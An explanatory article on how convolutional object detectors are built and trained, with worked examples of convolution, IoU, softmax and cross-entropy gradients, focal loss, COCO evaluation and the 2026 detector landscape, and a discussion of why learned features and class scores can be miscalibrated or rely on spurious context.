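# Convolutional neural networks for object detection: how features and class probabilities are learned, and why they can be wrong

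## What an object detector does and how it is built

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking its location. Cameras that count vehicles, watch for intruders or warn drivers about pedestrians depend on it. For the past decade, most object detectors have been convolutional neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic layers. Their parameters come from training on images in which people have marked the objects. Training determines both the visual patterns the network responds to and the class probability it assigns to each object it reports, and either can be wrong.

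Take a photograph from a camera on a car, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high. It shows two cars, a woman at a crossing, a bicycle against a railing, a litter bin, and a child half hidden behind one of the cars. A detector turns the photograph into a list such as this:

| Class | Box (left, top, right, bottom, in pixels) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| car | 90, 310, 330, 450 | 0.96 |
| person | 610, 250, 660, 400 | 0.91 |
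| bicycle | 700, 300, 790, 410 | 0.83 |
| car | 380, 320, 470, 380 | 0.74 |
| person | 880, 290, 915, 390 | 0.41 |

The last row, the litter bin, is a false detection, which is a box that matches no object of its class. The child is a missed detection because it has no row. A system that uses the list discards every box that scores below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removes the litter bin, but it would also remove a real pedestrian with a score of 0.41.

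A network can output a score of 0.99 even when it mislabels a litter bin, though people usually read the score as confidence. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, lists a "confidence score of 99%" among the results of one obstacle detector, next to its precision of 98%. Researchers call scores calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Only measurement can show whether a detector's scores meet this standard.

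Image classification is simpler than object detection. A classifier takes the whole image and outputs class probabilities, with no boxes. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction, saying that classification needs only a yes or no for each kind of object, while detection also needs the object's location. A detector must therefore process many candidate locations, which *Fast R-CNN* (2015) gives as one of the main reasons detection is harder.

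Researchers have run many of the experiments on learned features with classifiers rather than detectors. Some of their findings should carry over, since developers usually build a detector out of a classifier. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) trained the first 20 layers of their detector for about a week on ImageNet, a large collection of images with one class label each, before they added the layers that produce boxes. However, the later training on boxes supplies information about location that a classifier never receives. A flaw in a classifier is therefore a good reason to test detectors for the same flaw, but it does not show that detectors have it.

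### Convolution, feature maps and the receptive field

The basic operation can be done by hand. The patch of a greyscale image below shows a pale post between two dark areas, with larger numbers for brighter pixels. The 3×3 grid beside it is a filter for vertical edges.

```
image patch                     filter
10  10  10  90  90  90  10      -1  0  1
10  10  10  90  90  90  10      -1  0  1
10  10  10  90  90  90  10      -1  0  1
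10  10  10  90  90  90  10
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner, multiply each of its nine weights by the pixel beneath it, and add the products. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 10, so the total is 0. Move the filter one pixel to the right and each row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, for a total of 240. The next three positions give 240, 0 and −240. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the step that usually follows, replaces every negative number with zero:

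```
after the filter             after ReLU
0  240  240  0  -240         0  240  240  0  0
0  240  240  0  -240         0  240  240  0  0
```

The result is a feature map, a grid that records where in the image a pattern occurs and how strongly. This filter responds to the left edge of the post and, after ReLU, outputs zero at the right edge. A second filter with the signs reversed would do the opposite. A feature is any pattern in the image that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge, a wheel or a stretch of road. A real network learns its filter weights during training, instead of having an engineer set them to values such as −1, 0 and 1.

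Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that convolution differs from a fully connected layer in two ways. Each output depends on only a few inputs, and the same weights apply at every location. The filter therefore uses the same nine weights across the whole image, and if the post moves 100 pixels to the right, so does the response. A colour image arrives as three grids (red, green and blue), so a first-layer filter has three 3×3 slices and adds up their results. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. Each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input, so it can respond to arrangements of earlier features.

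Networks also shrink their maps on the way. One method is to move the filter by more than one pixel at a time, a distance known as the stride. For an input of width *i*, a filter of width *k*, *p* zeros of padding on each side and stride *s*, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The patch above is 7 wide and gives 5 outputs per row at stride 1, and 3 at stride 2. Pooling, the other method, slides a window over the map and keeps only the largest value or the average at each position. Small movements of an object then change the output very little, but the output also shows less precisely where the object is.

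A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. One 3×3 layer has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, and three in a row have a field of 7×7 (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021). Extra layers add to the field's width, while strides and pooling multiply it.

Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field affect its output more than pixels near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much a small change in each pixel alters the output. A central pixel is connected to the output by many paths and an edge pixel by very few, so influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. For *n* layers of *k*×*k* filters with equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(*n*(*k*²−1)/12). With twenty 3×3 layers, the nominal field is 41 pixels wide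 and the standard deviation is under 4. The proof covers networks with equal or random weights that are much simpler than any detector, but random networks with ReLU gave nearly the same shape in simulations. Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field, the area in which pixels have a non-negligible influence, grows during training.

### From features to boxes

Engineers divide a detector into a backbone, whose layers turn the image into features, and a head, whose layers turn those features into boxes, classes and scores. Families of detectors differ mostly in the head.

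*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known two-stage design. A backbone, for example VGG-16 with its 13 convolutional layers, turns the street photograph into a map of about 60×40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. A small network slides over this map, starting at each position from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For every anchor, it computes an "object or not" score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor towards the object, which gives roughly 20,000 candidate boxes for the photograph.

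Each output of that small network has a receptive field 228 pixels across. The woman at the crossing is only 50 pixels wide, so the features used to compute her score are also computed from the kerb, the road markings and whatever stands next to her. These surroundings are part of the context, which is everything in the image outside the object, and nothing in the architecture prevents them from affecting her score.

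Many of the 20,000 candidates overlap, and to thin them out the detector has to measure by how much. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The woman's true box is 50 pixels wide and 150 high, an area of 7,500. Suppose a candidate is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right and 15 too low. The shared area is 40 × 135 = 5,400, the combined area is 7,500 + 7,500 − 5,400 = 9,600, and the IoU is 0.56. For a distant pedestrian with a box of 10 × 30 pixels, the same displacement gives an IoU of zero.

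Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 in the first stage, which left about 2,000 boxes, and passed on the 300 with the highest scores. For each of these, the second stage cuts the matching region out of the feature map, pools it to a fixed size, and computes a refined box and a score for each class. The class scores come from softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. A last round of NMS removes duplicates among the refined boxes.

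The detector can lose an object at several points in this process. A box with a low score in the first stage never reaches the classifier. When Ren and colleagues took 100 proposals at random instead of the 100 with the highest scores, mean average precision (the usual accuracy measure, explained below) fell from 55.1% to 44.6%. NMS can also delete a correct box. If two people walk so close together that their boxes overlap beyond the limit, NMS keeps only one of the boxes.

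One-stage detectors skip the proposals. YOLO resizes the image to 448×448 pixels and divides it into a 7×7 grid. The cell that contains the centre of an object is assigned to detect it. Each cell outputs two boxes and one set of class probabilities, which makes 98 boxes per image. Redmon and colleagues, who built YOLO, defined a box's confidence as the probability that it contains an object times the IoU between that box and the true one. The detector multiplies this confidence by the class probability to get the final score. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean an uncertain class in a well-placed box or a clear class in a badly placed one. Because each cell predicts only two boxes and one class, YOLO performed poorly on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds.

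YOLO's head uses features from the entire image. Redmon and colleagues presented this as a strength and showed that YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, which classifies one region at a time. This access to context also lets a network learn that a certain background predicts a certain object.

The third family adds a transformer, a type of network that comes from machine translation and relates every element of its input to every other. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, in which a convolutional backbone still produces the feature map. The transformer updates each position of the map with information from all the others. It then uses the updated map to process a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and each query outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During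 training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one query, which teaches the network to avoid duplicates, so DETR has no anchors and no NMS. It did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones, and it needed very long training. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports that a successor, Deformable DETR, learns faster because it attends to a sparse set of positions.

### Precision, recall and the COCO benchmark

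Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes people have drawn. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with a human-drawn box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), reaches a set value, commonly 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as incorrect. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the labeled objects that it found.

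Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a small test set contains four people, and the detector outputs five "person" boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The third and fifth boxes are false positives.

| Threshold | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
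| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the example, recall rises in three steps of 0.25, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69. The mean of AP over all classes is called mean average precision (mAP), though many papers also call it AP. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.69. A high AP is therefore not evidence that the scores are probabilities. AP also summarises performance across all score thresholds, whereas a braking system uses a single threshold.

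Most published AP figures come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset by Lin and colleagues. COCO's main AP figure averages over several IoU thresholds, so loosely placed boxes earn only partial credit. The full collection has 328,000 images with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each. Each labelled object has a category, one of 80 in the 2014 release, and an outline of its pixels, from which software derives the tightest box. When an image had more than 10 to 15 objects of one kind, annotators marked the rest as a single "crowd" region, which the evaluation ignores. Eight paid workers searched each image for categories and again for individual objects, one worker drew each outline, and three to five others checked it.

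Two choices in the COCO dataset affect what a network can learn from it. First, Lin and colleagues wanted objects in everyday surroundings, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and preferred cluttered scenes to portraits of single objects. As a result, the images contain a lot of the context that goes with particular objects. Second, COCO includes object outlines as well as boxes, but a detector trained only on the boxes does not receive the outlines. Even the tightest box can contain mostly background, as Lin and colleagues show with a person in one such pose.

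### From the neocognitron to the detectors of 2026

Kunihiko Fukushima described the neocognitron in 1980, a network in which layers of units that respond to local patterns alternate with layers that pool those responses. Over the next two decades, Yann LeCun and others trained convolutional networks to read handwritten characters. Early object detectors instead used features designed by hand. Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a fast face detector in 2001 from a cascade of simple light-and-dark contrasts, and the general detectors that followed ran a classifier at many positions and scales. Detectors returned to learned features after a convolutional network succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet classification contest. R-CNN (2014) applied such a network to about 2,000 regions per image, which a separate program proposed, and Redmon and colleagues report that it took more than 40 seconds per image.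 *Fast R-CNN* reported a 213-fold gain in speed. Faster R-CNN moved the proposals into the network and reached 5 images a second with 73.2% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 20 classes. YOLO ran at 45 images a second with 63.4% mAP on the same benchmark. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) counts DetectorNet and OverFeat, which preceded YOLO, among the early one-stage designs.

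On COCO, transformer detectors are now more accurate than convolutional ones, which have also lost most of their speed advantage. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed recent models on the same graphics card, including YOLO26, the current YOLO model; RF-DETR and ECDet, which are transformer detectors; and the team's own model, GTR, which combines a recurrent backbone with a DETR-style head.

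| Size | YOLO26 | RF-DETR | ECDet | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 47.8 AP, 0.96 ms | 52.9 AP, 1.30 ms | 51.7 AP, 1.65 ms | 53.6 AP, 1.23 ms |
| M | 52.5 AP, 1.47 ms | 54.7 AP, 1.43 ms | 54.3 AP, 2.10 ms | 57.3 AP, 1.46 ms |
| L | 54.3 AP, 1.97 ms | 56.5 AP, 1.97 ms | 57.0 AP, 2.73 ms | 58.9 AP, 1.91 ms |
| X | 56.9 AP, 3.09 ms | 58.6 AP, 3.24 ms | 57.9 AP, 3.02 ms | 59.4 AP, 2.12 ms |

RF-DETR leads YOLO26 by about 5 points at the smallest size and by about 2 at the others. YOLO26 is clearly faster only at the smallest size, where it has 10 million parameters to RF-DETR's 32 million. The comparison is not neutral, because Feng and colleagues took their rivals' accuracy figures from the rivals' own publications, RF-DETR ran at different image sizes, and ECDet was not pre-trained on Objects365, an additional dataset of labelled boxes. *Le-DETR* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its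 own transformer model, with 55.1 AP in 6.68 ms against 53.9 in 8.51 ms for YOLOv8-X, an older YOLO. *Evaluation of Convolutional and Transformer-Based Detectors for Weed Detection in Tomato Plantations* (2026) calls RF-DETR the first real-time detector above 60 mAP on COCO, but none of the four versions in the table reaches that level.

Each family also now uses designs from the other. YOLO26 runs without NMS, as *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) describes, a feature that once distinguished DETR. RT-DETR, a widely used real-time transformer detector, keeps a convolutional backbone, and GTR has a 3×3 convolution in every block. Findings about convolutional features therefore apply directly to part of the transformer family, but they need a separate test for RF-DETR, whose backbone is a transformer.

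## How training on labelled boxes sets the weights

A detector's weights start partly or wholly random, and training changes them in many small steps. In each step, the software runs the network on a few labelled images and uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

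One candidate box is enough to show the arithmetic. Take the box around the bicycle that leans against a railing in the street photograph, and a network with only three outputs: pedestrian, bicycle and background. For each output the network computes a logit, an unbounded number that can be negative. Softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which sum to 11.212. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network gives pedestrian the highest probability, but the label is bicycle.

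The usual loss for classes is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class *y*:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

Here the loss is −ln 0.2424 = 1.42. The loss would have been 0.01 if the probability for bicycle had been 0.99, and 4.61 if it had been 0.01.

Substituting the softmax formula gives *L* = −*z*<sub>y</sub> + log Σ e^*z*<sub>j</sub>, and differentiating that gives a very simple gradient:

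$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where *y*<sub>k</sub> is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For this box the gradient is 0.66 for pedestrian, −0.76 for bicycle and 0.10 for background. A positive value means that lowering the logit would reduce the loss, and a negative value means that raising it would. These three numbers are the error that training carries back through the network.

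### Carrying the error back through the layers

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of feature activations, *z*<sub>k</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>kj</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>. The gradient for one weight is therefore the error of its output times the activation of its feature, (*p*<sub>k</sub> − *y*<sub>k</sub>)*a*<sub>j</sub>. The update subtracts a small multiple of that gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

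The multiplier η is the learning rate. Let the network have just two features, one that responds to wheels, with an activation of 1.0 in this box, and one that responds to vertical bars, with an activation of 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has this effect:

| Output | Error | Weight on wheels | Weight on bars | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.66 | 0.00 → −0.07 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
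| bicycle | −0.76 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.38 |
| background | 0.10 | −0.10 → −0.11 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.10 |

The loss falls from 1.42 to 0.96. The bicycle output's weight on the bars rose twice as much as its weight on wheels because the bars had twice the activation, even though they belong to the railing. Other images, such as one of a railing without a bicycle, can reverse this. The final weights depend on how much each feature helps reduce the loss over the whole training set.

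The same error changes the layers that compute the features. The gradient for a feature's activation is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight that connects the feature to that output. With the weights from before the update, this gives −0.46 for wheels and 0.52 for bars. Earlier layers therefore change so that, in this image, the wheel feature responds more strongly and the bar feature more weakly. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its output was positive and blocks it if its output was zero. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value.

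A convolution filter uses the same weights at every position, so its gradient adds up contributions from all of them. If δ<sub>ij</sub> is the error at position (*i*, *j*) of the feature map and *x* is the layer's input, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{uv}} = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

Each position contributes to the filter's gradient the patch of input beneath the filter, multiplied by the error there. In the previous section's example, the vertical-edge filter responded positively to the pale post at four positions, two in each row of the map. Suppose the error at each of them is −0.01, meaning that a stronger response would lower the loss. In each row of the map, one of the two patches has 10, 10, 90 in every row of pixels, and the other has 10, 90, 90. The gradient is then −0.4 for each weight in the filter's left column, −2.0 in the middle column and −3.6 in the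 right column. With a learning rate of 0.1, each row of the filter changes from (−1, 0, 1) to (−0.96, 0.20, 1.36). This makes the filter slightly more like the patches it responded to, which are dark on the left and bright on the right.

The software passes errors back to the previous layer by multiplying each one by the filter's weights, assigning the results to the inputs the filter covered, and adding them up where patches overlap. It repeats this procedure, called backpropagation, until it reaches the first layer. *Fast R-CNN* extended backpropagation through the step that cuts regions out of the feature map, so that the error from a single box could be used to adjust all the network's weights.

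Early and late layers shape each other because each layer's gradient depends on the current weights of the others. The error that reaches an early filter has already been multiplied by the later weights, so the filter changes in a direction that lowers the loss given those weights. In the next step, the later weights adjust to the changed features. No one labels features such as wheels or edges, so a filter comes to respond to wheels only if doing so lowers the loss on the boxes.

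Training repeats the step thousands of times, each time with the average gradient over a small batch of images. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, trained most versions of their one-stage detector, RetinaNet, for 90,000 steps of 16 images, or about 12 passes over the 115,000 COCO images they used. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by 10 after 60,000 steps and again after 80,000. Redmon and colleagues found that YOLO often diverged when training began at a high learning rate, so they raised the rate slowly at first. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26*, standard gradient descent needs roughly 600 passes over COCO to be competitive. YOLO26 shortens training with an optimiser that mixes the ordinary update with one adapted from language-model training.

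### From labelled boxes to training examples

Annotators label objects, but the loss needs a label for every candidate box. Detectors assign these labels using different matching rules, usually based on intersection over union (IoU). In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, Ren and colleagues labelled an anchor as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeded 0.7, or if no other anchor overlapped that box more. They labelled it as background if its IoU was below 0.3 for every object. In the previous section, the candidate slightly too far right and too low for the woman at the crossing had an IoU of 0.56, so these rules would normally exclude it from the loss. RetinaNet's limits are 0.5 and 0.4, so the same candidate becomes a training example of a person.

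The choice of limit affects accuracy. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, introduced R-CNN, which used a separate set of classifiers to produce its final scores. When they trained those classifiers, they counted a region as background if its IoU with the object was below 0.3. Raising that limit to 0.5 reduced mean average precision (mAP) by 5 points, and lowering it to 0 reduced mAP by 4 points.

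YOLO26 first selects the candidates whose centres lie inside the labelled box. It then ranks them by combining their current class score and their overlap with the labelled box, so the network's outputs influence which examples it learns from. During training, the network has two heads. One learns from up to ten candidates per object, and the other from only the best one, which teaches it to give a single box per object and makes non-maximum suppression unnecessary. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two heads' losses, and the weight shifts steadily from the first to the second as training proceeds.

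This kind of matching can miss very small objects. On YOLO26's finest feature map, candidate centres are 8 pixels apart, so an object narrower than that may contain none of them. In earlier versions, such an object matched no candidate, so it added nothing to the class loss or the box loss as an object, while the candidates around it still counted as background. YOLO26 treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it selects candidates, but uses the true size for the box loss.

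A candidate that matches no labelled box gets the background label. R-CNN added background as an extra class, so it had 21 outputs for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. The background class has no single appearance because it covers sky, tarmac, litter bins and any other object outside the list. It also covers pedestrians the annotators missed. Girshick and colleagues took no background examples from the 395,918 training images of the ImageNet detection contest because annotators had not boxed every object in them.

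Matched candidates also contribute a loss for position. In Faster R-CNN, the network outputs the shift of the box's centre as a fraction of the anchor's width and height, and the change in size as a logarithm:

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

The subscript *a* marks the anchor. For an anchor of the woman's size that is 10 pixels too far right and 15 too low, the correct outputs are −10/50 = −0.2 for the horizontal shift, −15/150 = −0.1 for the vertical shift, and 0 for both width and height. The loss on each output is half the squared error when the error is below 1 and grows linearly beyond that, which keeps one badly placed box from dominating a training step. If the network outputs four zeros, the position loss is 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025.

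The total loss is the class loss plus a multiple of the position loss, and Ren and colleagues found that results changed little over a wide range of multiples. Background candidates have no position loss because they have no true box. Later detectors use other formulas for the position loss. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the YOLO26 model, lists two for YOLOv10 (2024). One penalises low IoU directly, and the other, distribution focal loss, applies to a softmax over possible distances for each side of the box. YOLO26 omits distribution focal loss because it made the head larger and limited the size of the boxes.

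### The flood of background examples

RetinaNet computes a loss for about 100,000 candidate boxes, or anchors, per image, and almost all of them are background. Suppose 100 anchors match an object and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for each, while it gives background a probability of 0.99 for the rest. The loss on the 100 object anchors is 100 × 2.30 = 230. Each background anchor adds only 0.01, but together they add about 1,000, so most of the loss comes from anchors that the network already classifies correctly.

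Two-stage detectors reduce the flood by sampling. For each step, Ren and colleagues drew 256 anchors at random from one image, up to half of them objects, and Girshick and colleagues used 32 object regions and 96 background regions. Lin, who had also led the work on COCO, and his colleagues kept all the anchors and changed the loss. Their focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

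$$FL = -\alpha_t (1 - p_t)^{\gamma} \log p_t$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, γ controls how quickly easy examples lose influence, and α<sub>t</sub> is a fixed weight that depends on whether the example is an object or background. With γ = 2 and α<sub>t</sub> left out, the objects in the example above contribute a total of 187 to the loss, and the background anchors contribute a total of 0.1.

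On COCO, RetinaNet's training diverged with plain cross-entropy until Lin and colleagues set the last layer so that every anchor started with an object probability of 0.01. The detector then reached 30.2 AP. Adding a fixed weight that favoured objects raised this to 31.1, and focal loss raised it to 34.0. On a larger backbone, focal loss reached 36.0 AP, against 32.8 for the best version of a method that trains only on the examples with the highest loss. All these variants share one architecture, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss well.

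### Softmax, sigmoid and the objectness factor

RetinaNet and most recent one-stage detectors use no softmax for their classes. They apply a sigmoid to each logit separately:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is then a separate binary cross-entropy for each class, and its gradient with respect to each logit is again the probability minus the label. For the bicycle in the railing example, logits of 2.0 and 1.0 give scores of 0.88 for pedestrian and 0.73 for bicycle. These scores need not sum to one. Background needs no output of its own because it is labelled 0 for every class.

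Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three logits fall by 7, to −5.0, −6.0 and −6.9, softmax still gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, while the sigmoid scores for pedestrian and bicycle drop below 0.01. A softmax head can therefore reject a box only by giving background the highest logit, whereas a sigmoid head can do so by giving every class a low score.

Redmon and Farhadi (2018) replaced softmax with separate sigmoids in *YOLOv3* because they found softmax unnecessary for good accuracy and because it assumes that each box has exactly one class. In some datasets, one box can have both the labels "woman" and "person". Separate sigmoids can give both labels a probability near 1, which a softmax cannot do.

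Early YOLO versions also multiplied the class probability by an objectness factor. In the first version, this factor was the confidence described in the previous section, which Redmon and colleagues trained with squared error. The target was the predicted box's IoU with the true box if the predicted box was responsible for an object, and zero if the cell was empty. The gradient from empty cells often outweighed the gradient from cells with objects, so the loss multiplied the confidence error for empty boxes by 0.5 and the coordinate error by 5. In YOLOv3, the factor became a sigmoid with a target of 1 for the anchor that overlapped an object most. YOLOv3 left anchors out of the loss if they overlapped an object by more than 0.5 but were not the best match.

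In both versions, the class loss applies only where there is a labelled object. Suppose YOLOv3 gives a litter bin a person probability of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.43, for a score of 0.41. If litter bins appeared in training only as background, the class loss never trained the network to lower that 0.95, and only the objectness factor could reduce the score. Separating objectness from class probability may also explain why focal loss lowered YOLOv3's mAP by about 2 points. Redmon and Farhadi suggested that the objectness prediction already handled the easy background examples, but added, "We aren't totally sure."

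For each candidate box on COCO, YOLOv3 outputs 85 numbers: four for position, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. YOLO26 outputs 84 because it has no objectness number, so each of its class scores has to reflect both whether an object is present and what it is.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Drawing boxes takes a lot of work, so developers often train the backbone on another task first and then continue training it on boxes, a step called fine-tuning. Girshick and colleagues established this method for detection with R-CNN. They trained a network on ImageNet's whole-image labels, replaced its 1,000-class output layer with a randomly initialized one for the detection classes and background, and continued training on regions from PASCAL VOC at a tenth of the original learning rate.

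They also measured what fine-tuning added, using features from different depths of the network:

| Features taken from | mAP before fine-tuning | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| last convolutional layer, pooled | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| first fully connected layer | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| second fully connected layer | 44.7 | 54.2 |

The best result rose by 8.0 points, from 46.2 to 54.2. Separately trained classifiers produced the final scores in every row, so the gain came from better features, not from the softmax layer. The result from the convolutional features rose by only 3.1 points, and Girshick and colleagues concluded that training on ImageNet had already made those features general. Most of the gain came from the layers that combine them. The experiment used a network from 2012 and a small set of boxes, so the exact split may not hold for a modern detector trained on far more boxes. But it shows that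 a detector can learn most of its convolutional features from images without labelled boxes.

Later detectors kept this approach. RetinaNet began with backbones trained on ImageNet, and Redmon and colleagues doubled the image resolution when they moved from pretraining to training on boxes, because detection needs finer detail. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) says that transformer detectors often depend on large pretrained backbones. This is consistent with the continued use of pretraining, though the claim comes from a competing developer, which presents the dependence as a drawback.

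Developers now also start from complete detectors. YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26 that can search for classes named in text, starts with the weights of a trained YOLO26 detector. Its developers train it with text prompts, then fine-tune the result into two more versions, one that takes example images as prompts and one that needs no prompt. The weights of these two versions therefore reflect several rounds of training. A developer who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand local images adds another round, and may know little about the images used in the earlier ones.

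### The output that minimises the loss

The gradient formula also shows what output training aims at. Imagine 100 training candidates that look identical to the network, of which annotators labelled 70 as bicycle and 20 as pedestrian, while 10 matched no object. The network has to give all 100 the same probabilities. The average gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} (p_k - y_k^{(n)}) = p_k - q_k$$

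where *q*<sub>k</sub> is the share of the 100 with label *k*. It is zero only when *p*<sub>k</sub> = *q*<sub>k</sub>, that is, at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Cross-entropy with softmax has no other low point in the logits' probabilities, so this is the minimum. The average loss there is 0.80. A bolder output of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would cost 0.97, because it pays heavily for the 30 candidates that are not bicycles. **The loss is lowest when the output equals the frequency of each class, given the input, in the training data.**

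Binary cross-entropy with a sigmoid and squared error are also lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. The first YOLO uses squared error for its confidence score, so training pushes that score towards the average IoU, with empty cells counted as zero.

Two real candidates are almost never identical, but a version of the result holds for the last layer of any network. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient for each of its weights sums to zero over all training examples:

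$$\sum_n (p_k^{(n)} - y_k^{(n)})\, a_j^{(n)} = 0$$

At the minimum of the loss, the average probability for each class therefore equals the frequency of its label, when both are weighted by how strongly feature *j* responds. This applies to both the railing feature and the wheel feature. In practice the two values are only approximately equal, because developers usually stop training before the minimum and add a small penalty on large weights.

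If a network is large enough to tell every training example apart, the class frequency for each example is either 0 or 1. The network can then keep lowering the loss by pushing its scores towards those extremes, which is one way it can become overconfident. The frequencies also depend on which examples remain after matching and sampling. Suppose one in ten candidates with a certain appearance is a person, and sampling keeps all the people but only one in nine of the others. The output that minimises the loss is then 0.5, although the frequency in the images is 0.1.

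Focal loss also moves the minimum. For an input that carries the object label 80% of the time, the output that minimizes focal loss is about 0.63, with γ = 2 and equal weights for objects and background. A RetinaNet score is therefore not an estimate of frequency, even in theory, unless someone corrects it afterwards.

None of these formulas specifies which pixels belong to the object. The class loss uses only the probabilities and the label. If 90% of the training candidates with railing bars in view are bicycles, and the network has no better feature, the loss is lowest when the network gives those candidates a bicycle probability of 0.9. The bars would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training images but isn't part of a bicycle. The position loss rewards features that locate the object's outer edges, but it doesn't restrict which features the network uses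 to predict the class.

Designers have also supplied context on purpose. For example, Girshick and colleagues enlarged each region in R-CNN to include a 16-pixel border of its surroundings. Context helps when it predicts the object as reliably in use as in training.

Outlines of objects supply some of the information missing from boxes. The version of YOLO26 that draws outlines trains on them, with an additional loss, used only during training, for the class of each pixel. These labels still only mark where the bicycle is. A network can use the railing to classify those pixels as a bicycle, and if it is right, the loss will be just as low as if it had used the bicycle itself.

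## What inspection of trained networks shows about their features

Researchers cannot tell from the loss formulas which features a particular network has learned, so they examine the trained network itself. Most of the networks they have examined are classifiers, not detectors.

### What the layers respond to

A first-layer filter applies directly to pixels, so it can be viewed as a small colour picture. Deeper filters apply to other feature maps, so they can't be interpreted as pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected deeper activations back to pixels instead. They ran a photograph through an eight-layer ImageNet classifier and set all but one activation in a chosen layer to zero. They then worked back through the layers. In each one, they undid any pooling by returning each value to the position that had held the maximum, applied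 ReLU, and applied the layer's own filters flipped horizontally and vertically. The result shows which structures in the photograph produced the activation.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows feature activations projected back to pixels for the nine images that activated each feature map most strongly. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. One layer-5 map responded to the grass behind the objects in nine images that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. The projections do not show whether the classifier used the grass to choose a class.

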